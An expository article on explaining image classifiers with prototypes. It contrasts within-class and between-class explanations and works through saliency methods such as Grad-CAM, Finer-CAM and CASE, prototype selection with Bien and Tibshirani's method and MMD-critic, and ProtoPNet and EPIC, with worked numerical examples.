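# Intra-class and inter-class explanations of classifiers using prototypes

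## Prototypes, and the two questions they can answer

In machine learning, a prototype is a representative example, a part of an example, or the centre of a cluster of examples that a program compares with the inputs it classifies. Prototypes are useful for explanation because people can usually look at them. If a program labels a photograph "crow" because the photograph resembles a stored picture of a crow, the stored picture can help explain the label.

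That person might be asking what supports the label "crow", or why the program chose "crow" rather than another label, such as "magpie". A within-class explanation answers the first question, and a between-class explanation answers the second. Some authors call these "intra-class" and "inter-class" explanations.

### From pixels to a prediction

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps in sequence using numbers, called weights, learned from labelled examples. The first part of the network, the encoder, converts an image's grid of pixel values into a shorter list of numbers, called a vector. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. Distance in this space is usually a better measure of similarity than distance between pixel values, because moving a bird slightly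 to the left changes many pixel values even though the bird is the same.

The last part of the network turns the latent vector into one raw score for each class, called a logit. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. The ratio between the probabilities of two classes therefore depends only on the difference between their logits, so raising both logits by the same amount leaves the ratio unchanged.

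None of these numbers means much to a person. A common remedy is the saliency map, a heat map of the regions of the input image that most affected the model's output. An explanation by prototypes adds a second image and the claim that the input image resembles it.

### What counts as a prototype

Researchers use the word "prototype" loosely, and three forms are common. The simplest is a whole training example, such as one photograph of a crow that represents many similar photographs. The second is a part-prototype, which represents a region of an image, such as a beak. ProtoPNet is the best-known network that uses part-prototypes. The third is the centre of a cluster of latent vectors.

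A cluster centre may be an average, in which case no real image corresponds to it. *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) notes that methods for learning from very few examples often use the mean of a class as its prototype, without requiring the result to look like anything. Other clustering methods return actual data points as their centres, according to *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023). To explain a classification with an average, one has to show people the nearest real image or a reconstruction, which only approximates what the network uses.

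The idea is older than these neural networks. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued that people can handle categories through their clearest cases, without sharp boundaries. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, asked students to list the attributes of twenty members of each of six categories, including furniture and fruit, and compared the lists with earlier ratings of how typical each member was. The more attributes a member shared with the rest of its category, the more typical people found it, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.94. Computer scientists developed a related idea, case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and adapting its solution. Li and colleagues then built an early neural network that classifies by distance to learned prototypes. A network's prototype is a definite list of numbers in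 memory, whereas Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, called talk of a prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" for judgments of how typical something is. She also denied that the findings amount to any particular theory of mental processing, so they do not show that such a network sorts things as people do.

Li and colleagues built a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The encoder reduces the 784 pixels of an image to a vector of 40 numbers, and the network measures the squared distance from that vector to each of 15 prototype vectors. Each logit is a weighted sum of the 15 distances. One training term pulls every prototype towards at least one training image, and another pulls every training image towards at least one prototype. A decoder turns the prototypes back into pictures, most of which look like ordinary digits. The network reached 99.22% accuracy on test images,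 against 99.24% and 99.23% for two similar networks without the prototype layer, so using prototypes barely reduced accuracy on this easy task.

For one test image of a 6, the three nearest prototypes all look like sixes, at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41. The weights between prototypes and their own digits are mostly large and negative, because a large distance from a digit's prototype should count against that digit. The nearest prototype has a weight of −11.20, so it lowers the logit for 6 by only about 1.7. The prototype that looks like a 0 is 0.70 away and has a weight of −25.66, so it lowers the logit for 0 by about 18. The network gave the 6 a probability of 99.99%.

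Much of the winning digit's lead comes from penalties on the other digits. Showing the three similar sixes would be accurate but would leave out those penalties. A prototype's appearance also doesn't always show which class it supports. One of the 15 prototypes looks like a 2, but its strongest negative weight is for 7, followed closely by 8.

### Support and difference

An answer to "Why is this a husky?" gives support for that label, while an answer to "Why is this a husky rather than a malamute?" gives a difference between two similar-looking breeds of sled dog. Philosophers call the second kind of question contrastive. The fact is what happened, and the foil is the alternative that did not happen. In classification, the fact is the predicted class and the foil is a rival class.

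Under the philosopher Peter Lipton's Difference Condition (1990), an explanation of why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil) must cite a cause of the fact and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the foil's not happening. Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, applies this condition to a program that has correctly labelled a picture of a crow. The program can reasonably explain why the picture shows a crow by citing the beak, feathers, wings, feet and colour. But the beak, feathers, wings and feet don't explain why it shows a crow instead of a magpie, because magpies have them too and the person asking already knows that it is a bird. A useful answer mentions the white plumage that a magpie has and this bird lacks.

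So the same feature can be good evidence and a useless answer, and which it is depends on the rival. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a deliberately simple table of arthropods in which this is easy to check:

| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | no | 8 | no | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | no | 2 | yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | yes | 5 | yes | 4 |
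| Fly | 6 | no | 5 | yes | 2 |

An animal's six legs explain why it is a beetle rather than a spider, but in this table only its number of eyes explains why it is a beetle rather than a fly. A full explanation of why it is a beetle, without comparing it to a particular alternative, would have to cover every column.

Rosch's prototypical members have the attributes most representative of their own category and least representative of others. These two properties tend to go together in everyday categories, so one prototype can often answer both questions. But Rosch also observed that narrow categories share most of their attributes with their neighbours, as kitchen chairs do with living-room chairs. Dog breeds and bird species are narrow categories in this sense, so the attributes that make a husky very typical may mostly be ones that malamutes share.

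A dispute between the philosophers Lipton and David Lewis illustrates a subtler mistake. Lewis held that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we should cite a cause of the first that would not have been a cause of the second. For example, he went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash invited him. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton asks us to suppose that Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have caused a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

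In a network where every prototype belongs to a single class, a "crow beak" prototype raises the logit for crow and never the logit for magpie, so by Lewis's test it always counts as a reason for crow rather than magpie. But if the network also has a "magpie beak" prototype, the beak in the photograph may add the same amount to both logits, in which case it makes no difference to the gap between them. Lipton's condition rules out citing the beak in this case, because it requires us to check first for a corresponding contribution to the rival class. Lipton's test therefore seems clearly better for prototype networks.

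Two separate within-class explanations do not make a between-class explanation. If a reader sees a row of crow prototypes beside a row of magpie prototypes, they still have to find the difference themselves. Miller criticizes most work on contrastive questions in AI for never identifying the difference between the two cases, and argues that giving two complete explanations wastes the advantage of having a foil, the case used for contrast.

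The first question can still be worth asking. Miller, drawing on a survey of more than 250 publications, concludes that people's why-questions are contrastive even when nobody mentions the alternative. Some philosophers, including Van Bouwel and Weber, argue that people also ask plain questions because they are curious how a fact came about, and that a proper answer then traces the causes without a foil. The plain question is hard to dismiss for classifiers, because someone who wants to know whether a model identifies crows from the bird or from the telephone wire under it need not be thinking of magpies.

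If a person has a rival class in mind but does not name it, whoever prepares the explanation has to guess. The class with the second-highest logit is an obvious guess, but it may not be the one the person expected.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the prediction, such as adding a patch of white to the wing. Many authors treat "contrastive" and "counterfactual" as synonyms, while Poché and colleagues list counterfactuals as one type of contrastive explanation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes counterfactual explanations from contrastive ones, which clarify the difference between two outcomes. The distinction is less clear with only two classes, because any change of prediction is a change to the only other class. With two hundred species of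 bird, the smallest change that stops the classifier predicting "crow" may well make it predict "raven", which doesn't explain how a crow differs from a magpie.

### One prediction or a whole class

Both questions can be asked about a single prediction (a local explanation) or about the model's general behaviour (a global explanation). With prototypes, it is often useful to explain the general behaviour one class at a time.

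| | One prediction | A whole class |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class | Why is this bird a crow? | What do the crows share, and how do they vary? |
| Between-class | Why is this bird a crow rather than a magpie? | What separates crows from magpies? |

All four are questions about the classifier. A field guide might answer them differently and be right about the birds.

The digit network illustrates the within-class row. Its three prototypes for 6 differ in where the loop ends, which Li and colleagues interpret as different handwriting habits. These differences describe the class. For the single test image described earlier, it is more relevant that one of the three prototypes was much closer to it than the others.

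For the between-class row, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025), in *Why this and not that?*, give definitions in formal logic. They separate what distinguishes two things from the context the two share. For example, "cannot fly" is true of both cats and dogs, so it is part of the shared context when explaining why one animal is a cat and another a dog, though it would help to separate both from crows. For whole classes, they find two reasonable readings of "What is the difference?" The answer can be one smallest property that every member of the first class has and no member of the second has, or a full account of how the two classes differ. The first may be enough for a person who wants to tell two birds apart, but an auditor looking for a bad reason among several good ones needs the full account.

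Another question does not fit neatly into either column: why did the classifier label this image a crow and that one a magpie? Both outcomes happened, but for different inputs. Miller found no AI research that addressed this question, although some intensive-care clinicians in one study had wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. Explanations that show examples are well suited to this request, provided they also show how the cases differ.

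An answer at one level may not hold at the other. White plumage may separate magpies from crows in general, but a branch may hide the white feathers of a particular magpie. If the classifier still labels that photograph correctly, white plumage is not the reason, and we need an explanation of that single prediction to find out what is.

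## When a saliency map of one image is not enough

A saliency map is usually the first explanation to try, because it needs only the trained classifier and the image. Whether it is enough depends on what the viewer wants to know. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts the questions people bring to these maps by whether they ask what supports a class or what distinguishes it from another, and by whether they concern a narrow class such as husky or a broad group such as dog. The map itself doesn't show which of these questions it answers. For example, it may highlight fur that helps distinguish a husky from a Shih Tzu but not a dog from a cat.

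Suppose that a map of a crow photograph marks the wing. It leaves three things open:

- what the classifier detects there, which could be the colour, the outline of the feathers or a shadow;
- whether the wing favours crow over magpie, or counts equally for both;
- whether the classifier relies on wings when it labels other crows.

Elisha and colleagues' contrastive questions address only the second of these gaps, and each concerns a single image. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for images, describes the first gap as a missing conceptual level, meaning that a map doesn't show whether the model has learned "bird beak" or just "bright area".

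### Why two classes can get the same map

Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used saliency methods, shows how the second gap arises. The last layers of an image encoder produce small grids called feature maps, each recording where in the image one learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by how much the logit of the chosen class would rise if the values in that grid rose slightly. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image.

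In many networks, these weights are proportional to those the final layer uses to compute the logit, so two classes with similar final-layer weights get similar maps. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, two birds with blue bodies and differently coloured wings. For a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak, the maps for the two species are nearly identical and concentrate on the body. The blue body is evidence for "Blue Grosbeak", but it also raises the logit for "Grandala".

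Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025, *CASE*) tested how often saliency maps of one image highlight the same pixels for different classes. They took random samples of 1,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 varied classes, and from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of very small images, and kept the images that the network classified correctly. For each image, they made one map for the most probable class and one for the second most probable, then measured how much the top 5% of pixels in the two maps overlapped. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the median overlap was below 50%. This is a lenient standard, since two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by only about 5%.

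The test covered five established methods and CASE, a contrastive method that Williamson and colleagues propose. The results depended heavily on the network:

| Network and layer | Outcome of the overlap test |
|---|---|
| VGG-19 | CASE passed; most others failed, including Grad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM |
| ResNet-50 | CASE and Score-CAM passed; Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM failed |
| ConvNeXt-Large | CASE passed; several others had high overlap |
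| DenseNet-201, last convolutional layer | Nearly all methods passed |
| DenseNet-201, last normalization layer | CASE and Score-CAM passed (p < 0.0001); the other four failed (p = 1) |

A p-value of 1 in a one-sided test means that the data strongly favored the opposite conclusion, whereas a test can also fail because the data are inconclusive. So for those four methods, the two maps typically shared more than half of their top pixels.

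The two DenseNet rows come from the same network, so the choice of layer alone can determine the outcome. In the convolutional layer, fewer than 20 feature maps are active for an average class, and these differ from class to class. In the normalization layer, nearly all feature maps are active for every class. A report that a saliency method distinguishes classes should therefore name the layer as well as the network.

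When the saliency maps for "husky" and "malamute" overlap heavily, they do not show what separates the two classes. Both maps may still be correct. The classifier may use the same features for both classes, or different features in the same place, such as a brown wing for one bird and a blue wing for another. A saliency map shows only locations, so it looks the same in both cases.

### Making the map contrastive

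Instead of explaining the logit of one class, Grad-CAM can explain the margin, which is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of a rival class. Finer-CAM does nearly this. For each feature map, it multiplies the rival's weight by an adjustable strength and subtracts the result from the predicted class's weight before adding up the maps. Zhang and colleagues set the strength to 0.6 by default and average the results over the three most similar classes.

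CASE instead removes shared evidence by looking up the classes that the network most often confuses with the predicted class and averaging their gradients (the lists of numbers from which the weights come). It then removes the part of the predicted class's gradient that points in the same direction as that average.

A made-up example shows how the methods differ. Suppose that a network has only two feature maps, one for a blue body and one for the Blue Grosbeak's wing colour, and that both have the value 1 in a photograph. The final-layer weights for "Blue Grosbeak" are 5 and 3, and those for "Grandala" are 6 and 0, so the logits are 8 and 6. With Grandala as the only rival, the methods assign these values:

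| Method | Blue body | Wing colour |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for Blue Grosbeak | 5 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM for Grandala | 6 | 0 |
| Finer-CAM, strength 0.6 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Full subtraction | −1 | 3 |
| CASE | 0 | 3 |

Both Grad-CAM maps are strongest on the body, and all three contrastive methods move the emphasis to the wing. But only full subtraction adds up to the actual margin of 2, and only it shows that the blue body counts slightly against "Blue Grosbeak" in this comparison. Finer-CAM's default still shows the body as support, while CASE shows it as irrelevant because CASE removes a shared direction regardless of which class gets more from it.

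CASE's design also favors it on the overlap test. If two classes are each other's only contrast and their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.9, what remains of the gradients after the removal has a cosine similarity of −0.9. More similar classes therefore get more opposed CASE maps. Williamson and colleagues used three contrast classes in their main experiments, which weakens this effect, but low overlap is still partly a product of the design, so it is not independent evidence that the maps are right.

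Another check is to delete the marked pixels and measure how far the network's confidence falls. On VGG-19, it fell by an average of 0.132 for CASE, 0.147 for Score-CAM and 0.154 for LayerCAM. On ConvNeXt, CASE did better than LayerCAM, with an average fall of 0.205 compared with 0.169. Williamson and colleagues suggest that deleting strong features shared between classes can reduce confidence more than deleting distinctive ones. That seems right, and it makes the fall in confidence a poor test of a between-class explanation.

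Zhang and colleagues instead measure how much more the predicted class's score falls than its closest rival's. On CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, deleting the top 5% of pixels gave a relative fall of 0.112 with Finer-CAM, slightly better than the 0.101 with Grad-CAM.

### Contrast with every rival, or with real examples

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare the predicted class with all the others at once. They subtract a weighted average of the other classes' maps from the predicted class's map. The weights are the softmax of the other classes' logits, so if there are only two other classes, with logits of 6 and 4, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

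This is the same as explaining the predicted class's probability instead of its logit. If p is that probability and q is the probability of one rival, a small rise in the predicted class's logit changes p at the rate p(1 − p), and a small rise in the rival's logit changes p at the rate −pq. Dividing both rates by p(1 − p) leaves 1 for the predicted class and −q/(1 − p) for the rival, where q/(1 − p) is the rival's weight in a softmax over the rivals alone. One backward pass from the probability therefore gives the contrastive map.

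Wang and Wang tested this on bird photographs whose second most probable class had a probability above 0.1. They blurred parts of each image and measured the second class's share of the top two classes' combined probability, which averaged 0.290 at the start. The share should rise if only the regions marked as favouring that class stay sharp, and fall if only those marked as opposing it stay sharp.

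| Second class's share of the top two | Ordinary Grad-CAM | Contrastive Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Only favourable regions kept | 0.406 | 0.776 |
| Only unfavourable regions kept | 0.418 | 0.137 |

With ordinary Grad-CAM, keeping the favourable regions gave almost the same result as keeping the unfavourable ones, so the map's division of regions was close to useless for the choice between these two classes.

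Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment with their own code and got similar values of 0.461 and 0.759 for the favourable regions. Their heat maps did not look like the published ones, which had much smaller negative areas, and they attribute this to missing details about how Wang and Wang drew them. They also corrected an equation in a related experiment. The numerical evidence for contrastive maps is therefore stronger than the visual evidence, which matters because users see only the picture.

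A map that explains the probability of "crow" does not let the user choose which class to compare it with. If "raven" is the only other likely class, the map mostly contrasts crow with raven, even if the user asked about magpies. To compare crow with a specific class, it is better to explain the margin between the two directly.

Comparing a class with a whole group is harder than comparing it with a single rival. Elisha and colleagues answer "Why a sports car and not other cars?" by subtracting the sum of the other cars' scores from the sports car's score. Their car group has ten classes, so a feature that supports all ten equally is added once and subtracted nine times, which makes it look like strong evidence against "sports car". Subtracting the average instead would cancel it. They report much lower scores for this question than for a contrast with a single rival (4.5 against 22.6 for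 Grad-CAM with ResNet-50 on ImageNet) and conclude that this question is harder. However, the two scores use different formulas, and subtracting the sum may also contribute to the gap.

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the image with a group of real examples instead of another logit. It subtracts the group's average latent vector from the image's vector, then adjusts the difference for how much the group's members vary. If the features vary independently, this means dividing each feature's difference by that feature's variance. A difference of 1 in a feature with variance 0.25 gets a weight of 4, while a difference of 2 in a feature with variance 4 gets only 0.5. DiffCAM uses these weights to combine the feature maps.

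The group can be a rival class, all other classes or the image's own class. Li, Zhao and colleagues used the image's own class for handwritten zeros that a network had misclassified, mostly as sixes. The maps marked the breaks in the loop and stray curves or dots that distinguished these zeros from ordinary ones. This begins to address the third gap, because it relates one image to the rest of its class.

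The group average is a prototype in the sense of a cluster centre, although the user never sees it. DiffCAM does not use the classifier's logits to compute its weights, so it can highlight a difference between a crow and magpies that does not affect the classifier's choice between them.

### What still needs a prototype

Contrastive saliency largely shows where the evidence for one class over another lies, but not what that evidence is. Wang and Wang acknowledge that their explanations are still only heat maps of the input. A map that marks the Blue Grosbeak's wing leaves the reader to guess whether its colour, pattern or shape matters. A prototype narrows the possibilities by showing another wing that the network treats as similar, though the reader may still have to work out which property the two share.

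Missing features are a bigger problem, because a saliency map of a crow photograph cannot mark the white plumage that a magpie would have. A contrastive map can at best highlight the black feathers where the white would have been, which helps only readers who already know what a magpie looks like. A magpie prototype can show the white patch, and its low activation can show that the network did not detect one in the photograph.

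Maps of single images also don't explain a class as a whole. Someone could look through a hundred maps of crows and notice that many mark the beak, but they would have to group the maps themselves unless a program grouped them by prototype. If the classifier already uses prototypes, the program only needs to count how many crow images activate each one.

### What a saliency map does better

Networks with built-in prototypes need special training, whereas Grad-CAM works on most existing image networks as they are, with one forward and one backward pass. Contrastive saliency maps need little extra computation. CASE needs one extra gradient for each contrast class, and its results barely changed when Williamson and colleagues varied the number of contrast classes from one to ten.

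A saliency map also marks a place in the user's own image. If a user worries that a classifier recognizes crows by the telephone wire under them, a map that marks the wire is a quick and useful warning. With a chest X-ray, a doctor may mostly want to know where the classifier looked. DiffCAM matched the areas experts had marked for pneumonia somewhat better than Grad-CAM did, scoring 0.492 against 0.467 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

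The places a saliency map highlights are less exact than they look. Wang and Wang's maps had 14 by 14 cells stretched over 224 by 224 pixels, so each cell covered a square 16 pixels wide. Methods for locating part-prototypes in an image also make errors.

For many users, the best explanation combines a saliency map, which marks a region of the image, with a prototype, which shows what the network matched that region to.

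| The user's question | A suitable explanation |
|---|---|
| Where is the evidence for "crow" in this image? | Saliency map of the crow logit |
| Where is the evidence for crow rather than magpie? | Saliency map of the margin |
| What did the network match in that place? | The part-prototype, beside the marked region |
| What would a magpie have that this bird lacks? | Magpie prototypes, with their activations on this image |
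| How does this crow differ from most crows? | DiffCAM map with other crows as the group, beside typical crows |
| Does the same evidence hold for other crows? | Crow prototypes, with the share of crows that activate each |

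## Choosing or learning the prototypes

Researchers can choose real examples from the data as prototypes, train a network that learns prototypes while it learns to classify, or extract prototypes from an existing network. Each method balances making prototypes typical of their class with making them unlike other classes, and that balance limits what the prototypes can explain.

### Choosing real examples

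The simplest approach picks a few training examples to stand for the rest. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, turned this into an optimization problem. Draw a ball of fixed radius around each prototype, and say that the prototype covers every training example inside its ball. Good prototypes for a class cover many of its members and few members of other classes, and there aren't many of them. The best set minimizes this cost:

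cost = Σᵢ ξᵢ + Σᵢ ηᵢ + λ × (number of prototypes)

Here ξᵢ is 1 if no prototype from example i's own class covers it, and 0 otherwise. ηᵢ is the number of prototypes from other classes that cover example i, and λ is the penalty for each prototype used. The ξ term provides within-class evidence by rewarding prototypes that represent their class, while the η term provides between-class evidence by penalizing prototypes that also cover examples of other classes.

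Finding the cheapest set exactly is impractical for large collections, so Bien and Tibshirani prefer a greedy procedure. It adds whichever candidate lowers the cost most, and stops when no candidate lowers it. A candidate's gain is the number of members of its own class that it newly covers, minus the number of foreign examples it covers, minus λ. Suppose that λ is 1 and that the procedure is considering three photographs as crow prototypes:

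| Candidate | Crows newly covered | Magpies covered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 8 − 2 − 1 = 5 |
| B | 3 (earlier prototypes cover 6 more) | 0 | 3 − 0 − 1 = 2 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 10 − 9 − 1 = 0 |

The procedure adds A. It would never add C, although C represents more crows than A does, because C lies among the magpies too.

Bien and Tibshirani generally set λ, the penalty for each prototype, to 1 divided by the number of training examples, so that it only breaks ties. This suits a classifier better than an explanation, because it can leave more prototypes than anyone will look through. On 7,291 images of handwritten digits, their most accurate solution had 3,372 prototypes, and the last 2,914 of these each covered only one new image, the prototype itself. Setting λ to 1 or more prevents this but makes the classifier somewhat less accurate.

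Because the radius is fixed, the number of prototypes a class receives is a rough measure of its variety. In the same experiment, the solution kept only 7 of the 1,005 images of the digit 1 but 493 of the 1,194 images of 0, because people write 1 in much the same way and 0 in many ways. The first prototype, a 1, covered 986 images of its own digit and 4 of others. The method also chose 7s with and without a serif, but avoided 7s that look like a 1.

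That last choice can leave whole groups without a prototype. This happened in a second experiment, with proteins, because every candidate in those groups had too many members of the other class nearby. With digits, the prototypes show what a clear 7 looks like, but there may be none that resembles a 1-like 7 to help explain why the classifier read it as a 7.

This procedure needs only labels and a table of distances between examples, so it can run without a classifier. If the distances come from pixels and the labels from people, the prototypes describe the data rather than a classifier. To explain a particular network, it makes more sense to measure distances in that network's latent space and use its predicted classes as the labels. The procedure can stay the same, since it accepts any measure of dissimilarity.

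### Adding what the prototypes leave out

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* that prototypes are rarely enough to convey a complex dataset. In their slides, they worry that people over-generalize from typical cases. Their method, MMD-critic, therefore selects prototypes and then "criticisms", examples that the prototypes represent badly.

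MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections differ. It relies on a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of any two examples. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), which used MMD-critic to find the prototypes of a class, breaks the squared discrepancy into three averages:

MMD² = (similarity among prototypes) − 2 × (similarity between prototypes and data) + (similarity among data)

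MMD-critic uses a greedy search, each time adding the prototype that makes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the data and the prototypes smallest. To find criticisms, it then uses the witness function, which *Understanding collections of related datasets using dependent MMD coresets* (2020) defines as an example's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. An example with a high value resembles a fair part of the data but few of the prototypes.

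Suppose eight of ten crow photographs show ordinary black birds and two show birds with white patches on their wings. If the similarity is 1 between photographs of the same kind and 0 otherwise, the average similarity among the data is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A black crow as the only prototype gives 1 − 2 × 0.8 + 0.68 = 0.08, and a white-patched crow gives 1 − 2 × 0.2 + 0.68 = 1.28, so the search picks a black crow. The witness function is then 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for the black crows and 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 for the white-patched ones, so a white-patched crow becomes the criticism.

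With two prototypes, one crow of each kind gives 0.18, which is worse than the 0.08 from two black crows, so the second prototype is also black. Only the third is white-patched. Because MMD-critic is designed to match the proportions of the data, it may select many prototypes before it selects one from a minority. Criticisms show the minority immediately, and the method also requires the criticisms to differ from each other.

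Kim and colleagues tested prototypes and criticisms in a pilot study where people had to assign a new image to one of two groups. *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which images to have annotators label, reports that the participants did best when they saw both. The pilot had only three participants, who answered 21 questions each, so this is weak evidence.

MMD-critic works on one group at a time and builds in no between-class evidence. Its criticisms come from the same category as the prototypes, as *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) points out. A white-patched crow shows how crows vary, and if it also happens to look like a magpie, that is luck. *Comparative Document Summarisation via Classification* (2018) supplies the missing part for groups of documents by maximizing

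−MMD²(prototypes, own group) + λ × MMD²(prototypes, other groups)

The added term rewards prototypes that differ from the other groups. In the paper, plain MMD-critic did markedly worse at tasks that involve comparing groups, as one would expect, since it doesn't compare groups when choosing prototypes.

### Learning parts while learning to classify

A whole photograph of a crow leaves it unclear which part of the bird matters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, addressed this with ProtoPNet, which learns part-prototypes during training and computes its logits from them. It classifies an image in five steps:

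1. The encoder turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of latent vectors. Each vector, or patch, corresponds roughly to a square 32 pixels wide.
2. The network computes the squared distance d² between every patch and every prototype, which is a vector of the same length.
3. It converts each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.
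4. For each prototype, it keeps only the largest of the 49 similarities. This is the prototype's activation, and the winning patch shows where in the image the match occurred.
5. A linear layer multiplies the activations by weights and adds them up to give a logit for each class.

In one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for that species' head had an activation of 3.954, and the prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow had 1.447. The formula implies squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Because of the logarithm, activation rises steeply as the distance approaches zero, so a patch that is only fairly close to a prototype contributes little.

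Chen and colleagues gave each of 200 bird species ten prototypes of its own. They first trained the encoder and the prototypes together, with the weights of the linear layer fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The quantity to minimize was the ordinary classification loss plus weighted amounts of two further terms. Write D(i, C) for the smallest squared distance between any patch of training image i and any prototype in the set C. The terms are then

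Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ D(i, prototypes of i's own class)

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ D(i, prototypes of all other classes)

where n is the number of training images. If some patch of a crow photograph is 0.2 from the nearest crow prototype and the nearest foreign prototype is 0.5 from any patch, the photograph adds 0.2 to the first sum and −0.5 to the second.

The cluster term, Clst, supports the within-class view, falling when every crow photograph has a patch close to some crow prototype. Since only the nearest prototype counts, one good prototype can satisfy the term while the other nine go unused, so later networks add terms for diversity within a class. The separation term, Sep, supports the between-class view, falling when photographs of other birds are far from the crow prototypes. The fixed negative weights also encourage this separation, because a magpie photograph that activates a crow prototype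 lowers the magpie logit and raises the classification loss.

The two terms conflict when classes share a feature. A prototype for the Blue Grosbeak's blue body would reduce Clst, but it would also match photographs of Grandalas, which would make Sep worse. Training therefore favours parts that are common in one class and rare in the others, much like Rosch's prototypical members of a category. ProtoPNet's prototypes are therefore more useful for telling birds apart than a plain sample of parts would be, but they describe each bird in a biased way, and ten prototypes of a grosbeak may leave out its most conspicuous feature.

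Sep also contrasts classes only coarsely. It pushes an image away from the nearest prototype of any other class, and nothing in the finished prototype shows which class that was. A prototype of a crow's beak may separate crows from sparrows but not from ravens.

After this stage the prototypes are still arbitrary vectors, so Chen and colleagues replace each one with the nearest patch from a training image of the same class, a step called projection. They can then show the user a crop around a patch whose vector the network uses, without the decoder that Li and colleagues needed for their digits. Finally, Chen and colleagues retrain the linear layer with a penalty that moves the weights between prototypes and other classes towards zero, to make the network rely less on reasoning of the form "this is a crow because it is not a sparrow". Each class's score is then mostly a sum of support from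 its own prototypes, so comparing two classes means comparing their sums.

Projection moves the prototypes, so it can change the logits. Chen and colleagues prove that, if no prototype moves too far, the correct class's logit falls by at most m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)) and every other logit rises by at most the same amount. Here m is the number of prototypes per class and δ, between 0 and 1, reflects how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always above 2, so with ten prototypes per class the bound is at least 10 log 2, or about 6.9. The prediction is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if its margin over the runner-up is about 14 or more. Actual changes may be far smaller than the bound, but people tend to ask "why a crow rather than a raven?" when the margin is small, and the theorem gives no guarantee in those cases. Anyone who explains a margin should compute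 it after projection.

On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet's accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%, depending on the encoder. It was more accurate than the same network without prototypes with two encoders, and 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points less accurate with the other four. In 2018 this was good evidence that a network could compute its predictions from visible parts without losing much accuracy.

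### Extracting prototypes from a trained network

Training a ProtoPNet gives its owner a new classifier with an explanation. It doesn't explain the classifier that a hospital, say, already uses.

One way to choose prototypes is to run k-means, a standard clustering method, separately on each class's latent vectors from the existing network and use the centres as prototypes. This uses only within-class evidence, since each class's centres ignore the other classes. In Bien and Tibshirani's work, this led k-medoids, a related method that uses real examples as centres, to produce an erratic boundary where classes overlapped. If a new rule that assigns inputs to the nearest centre replaces the network's final layer, the explanation applies to that rule, not to the original network. It's worth checking how often the rule and the original network agree before showing anyone the prototypes.

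Recent work tries to leave the classifier's predictions unchanged. *TraNCE* (2025) breaks the feature maps of a trained network into recurring concepts, such as an eye or an ear, and uses MMD-critic to choose training images that represent each concept. *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) goes further by rewriting the end of the network without changing its output.

EPIC applies to networks that average each feature map over the image and pass the averages to a single linear layer. It treats each feature map as a prototype, illustrated by the five training images that activate the map most. In an ordinary network these images often have little in common, because one feature map responds to several different things. EPIC therefore inserts a matrix U that recombines the feature maps, and multiplies the linear layer's weights by the inverse of U. The two operations cancel out, so the logits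 stay the same.

EPIC learns U by maximizing what Borycki and colleagues call purity. Purity is a feature map's value divided by the length of the whole latent vector, both taken at the place where the map is strongest in one of its prototype images. The second map's purity is 4/5 for the vector (3, 4) and 1 for (0, 4). Training starts with 100 images per feature map and ends after 20 rounds with five, and the images are chosen again every two rounds. The original network stays frozen. With EPIC, a ResNet-50 kept its accuracy of 80.8% on ImageNet, while InfoDisent, an earlier method that retrains the network's final part, reached 67.8%.

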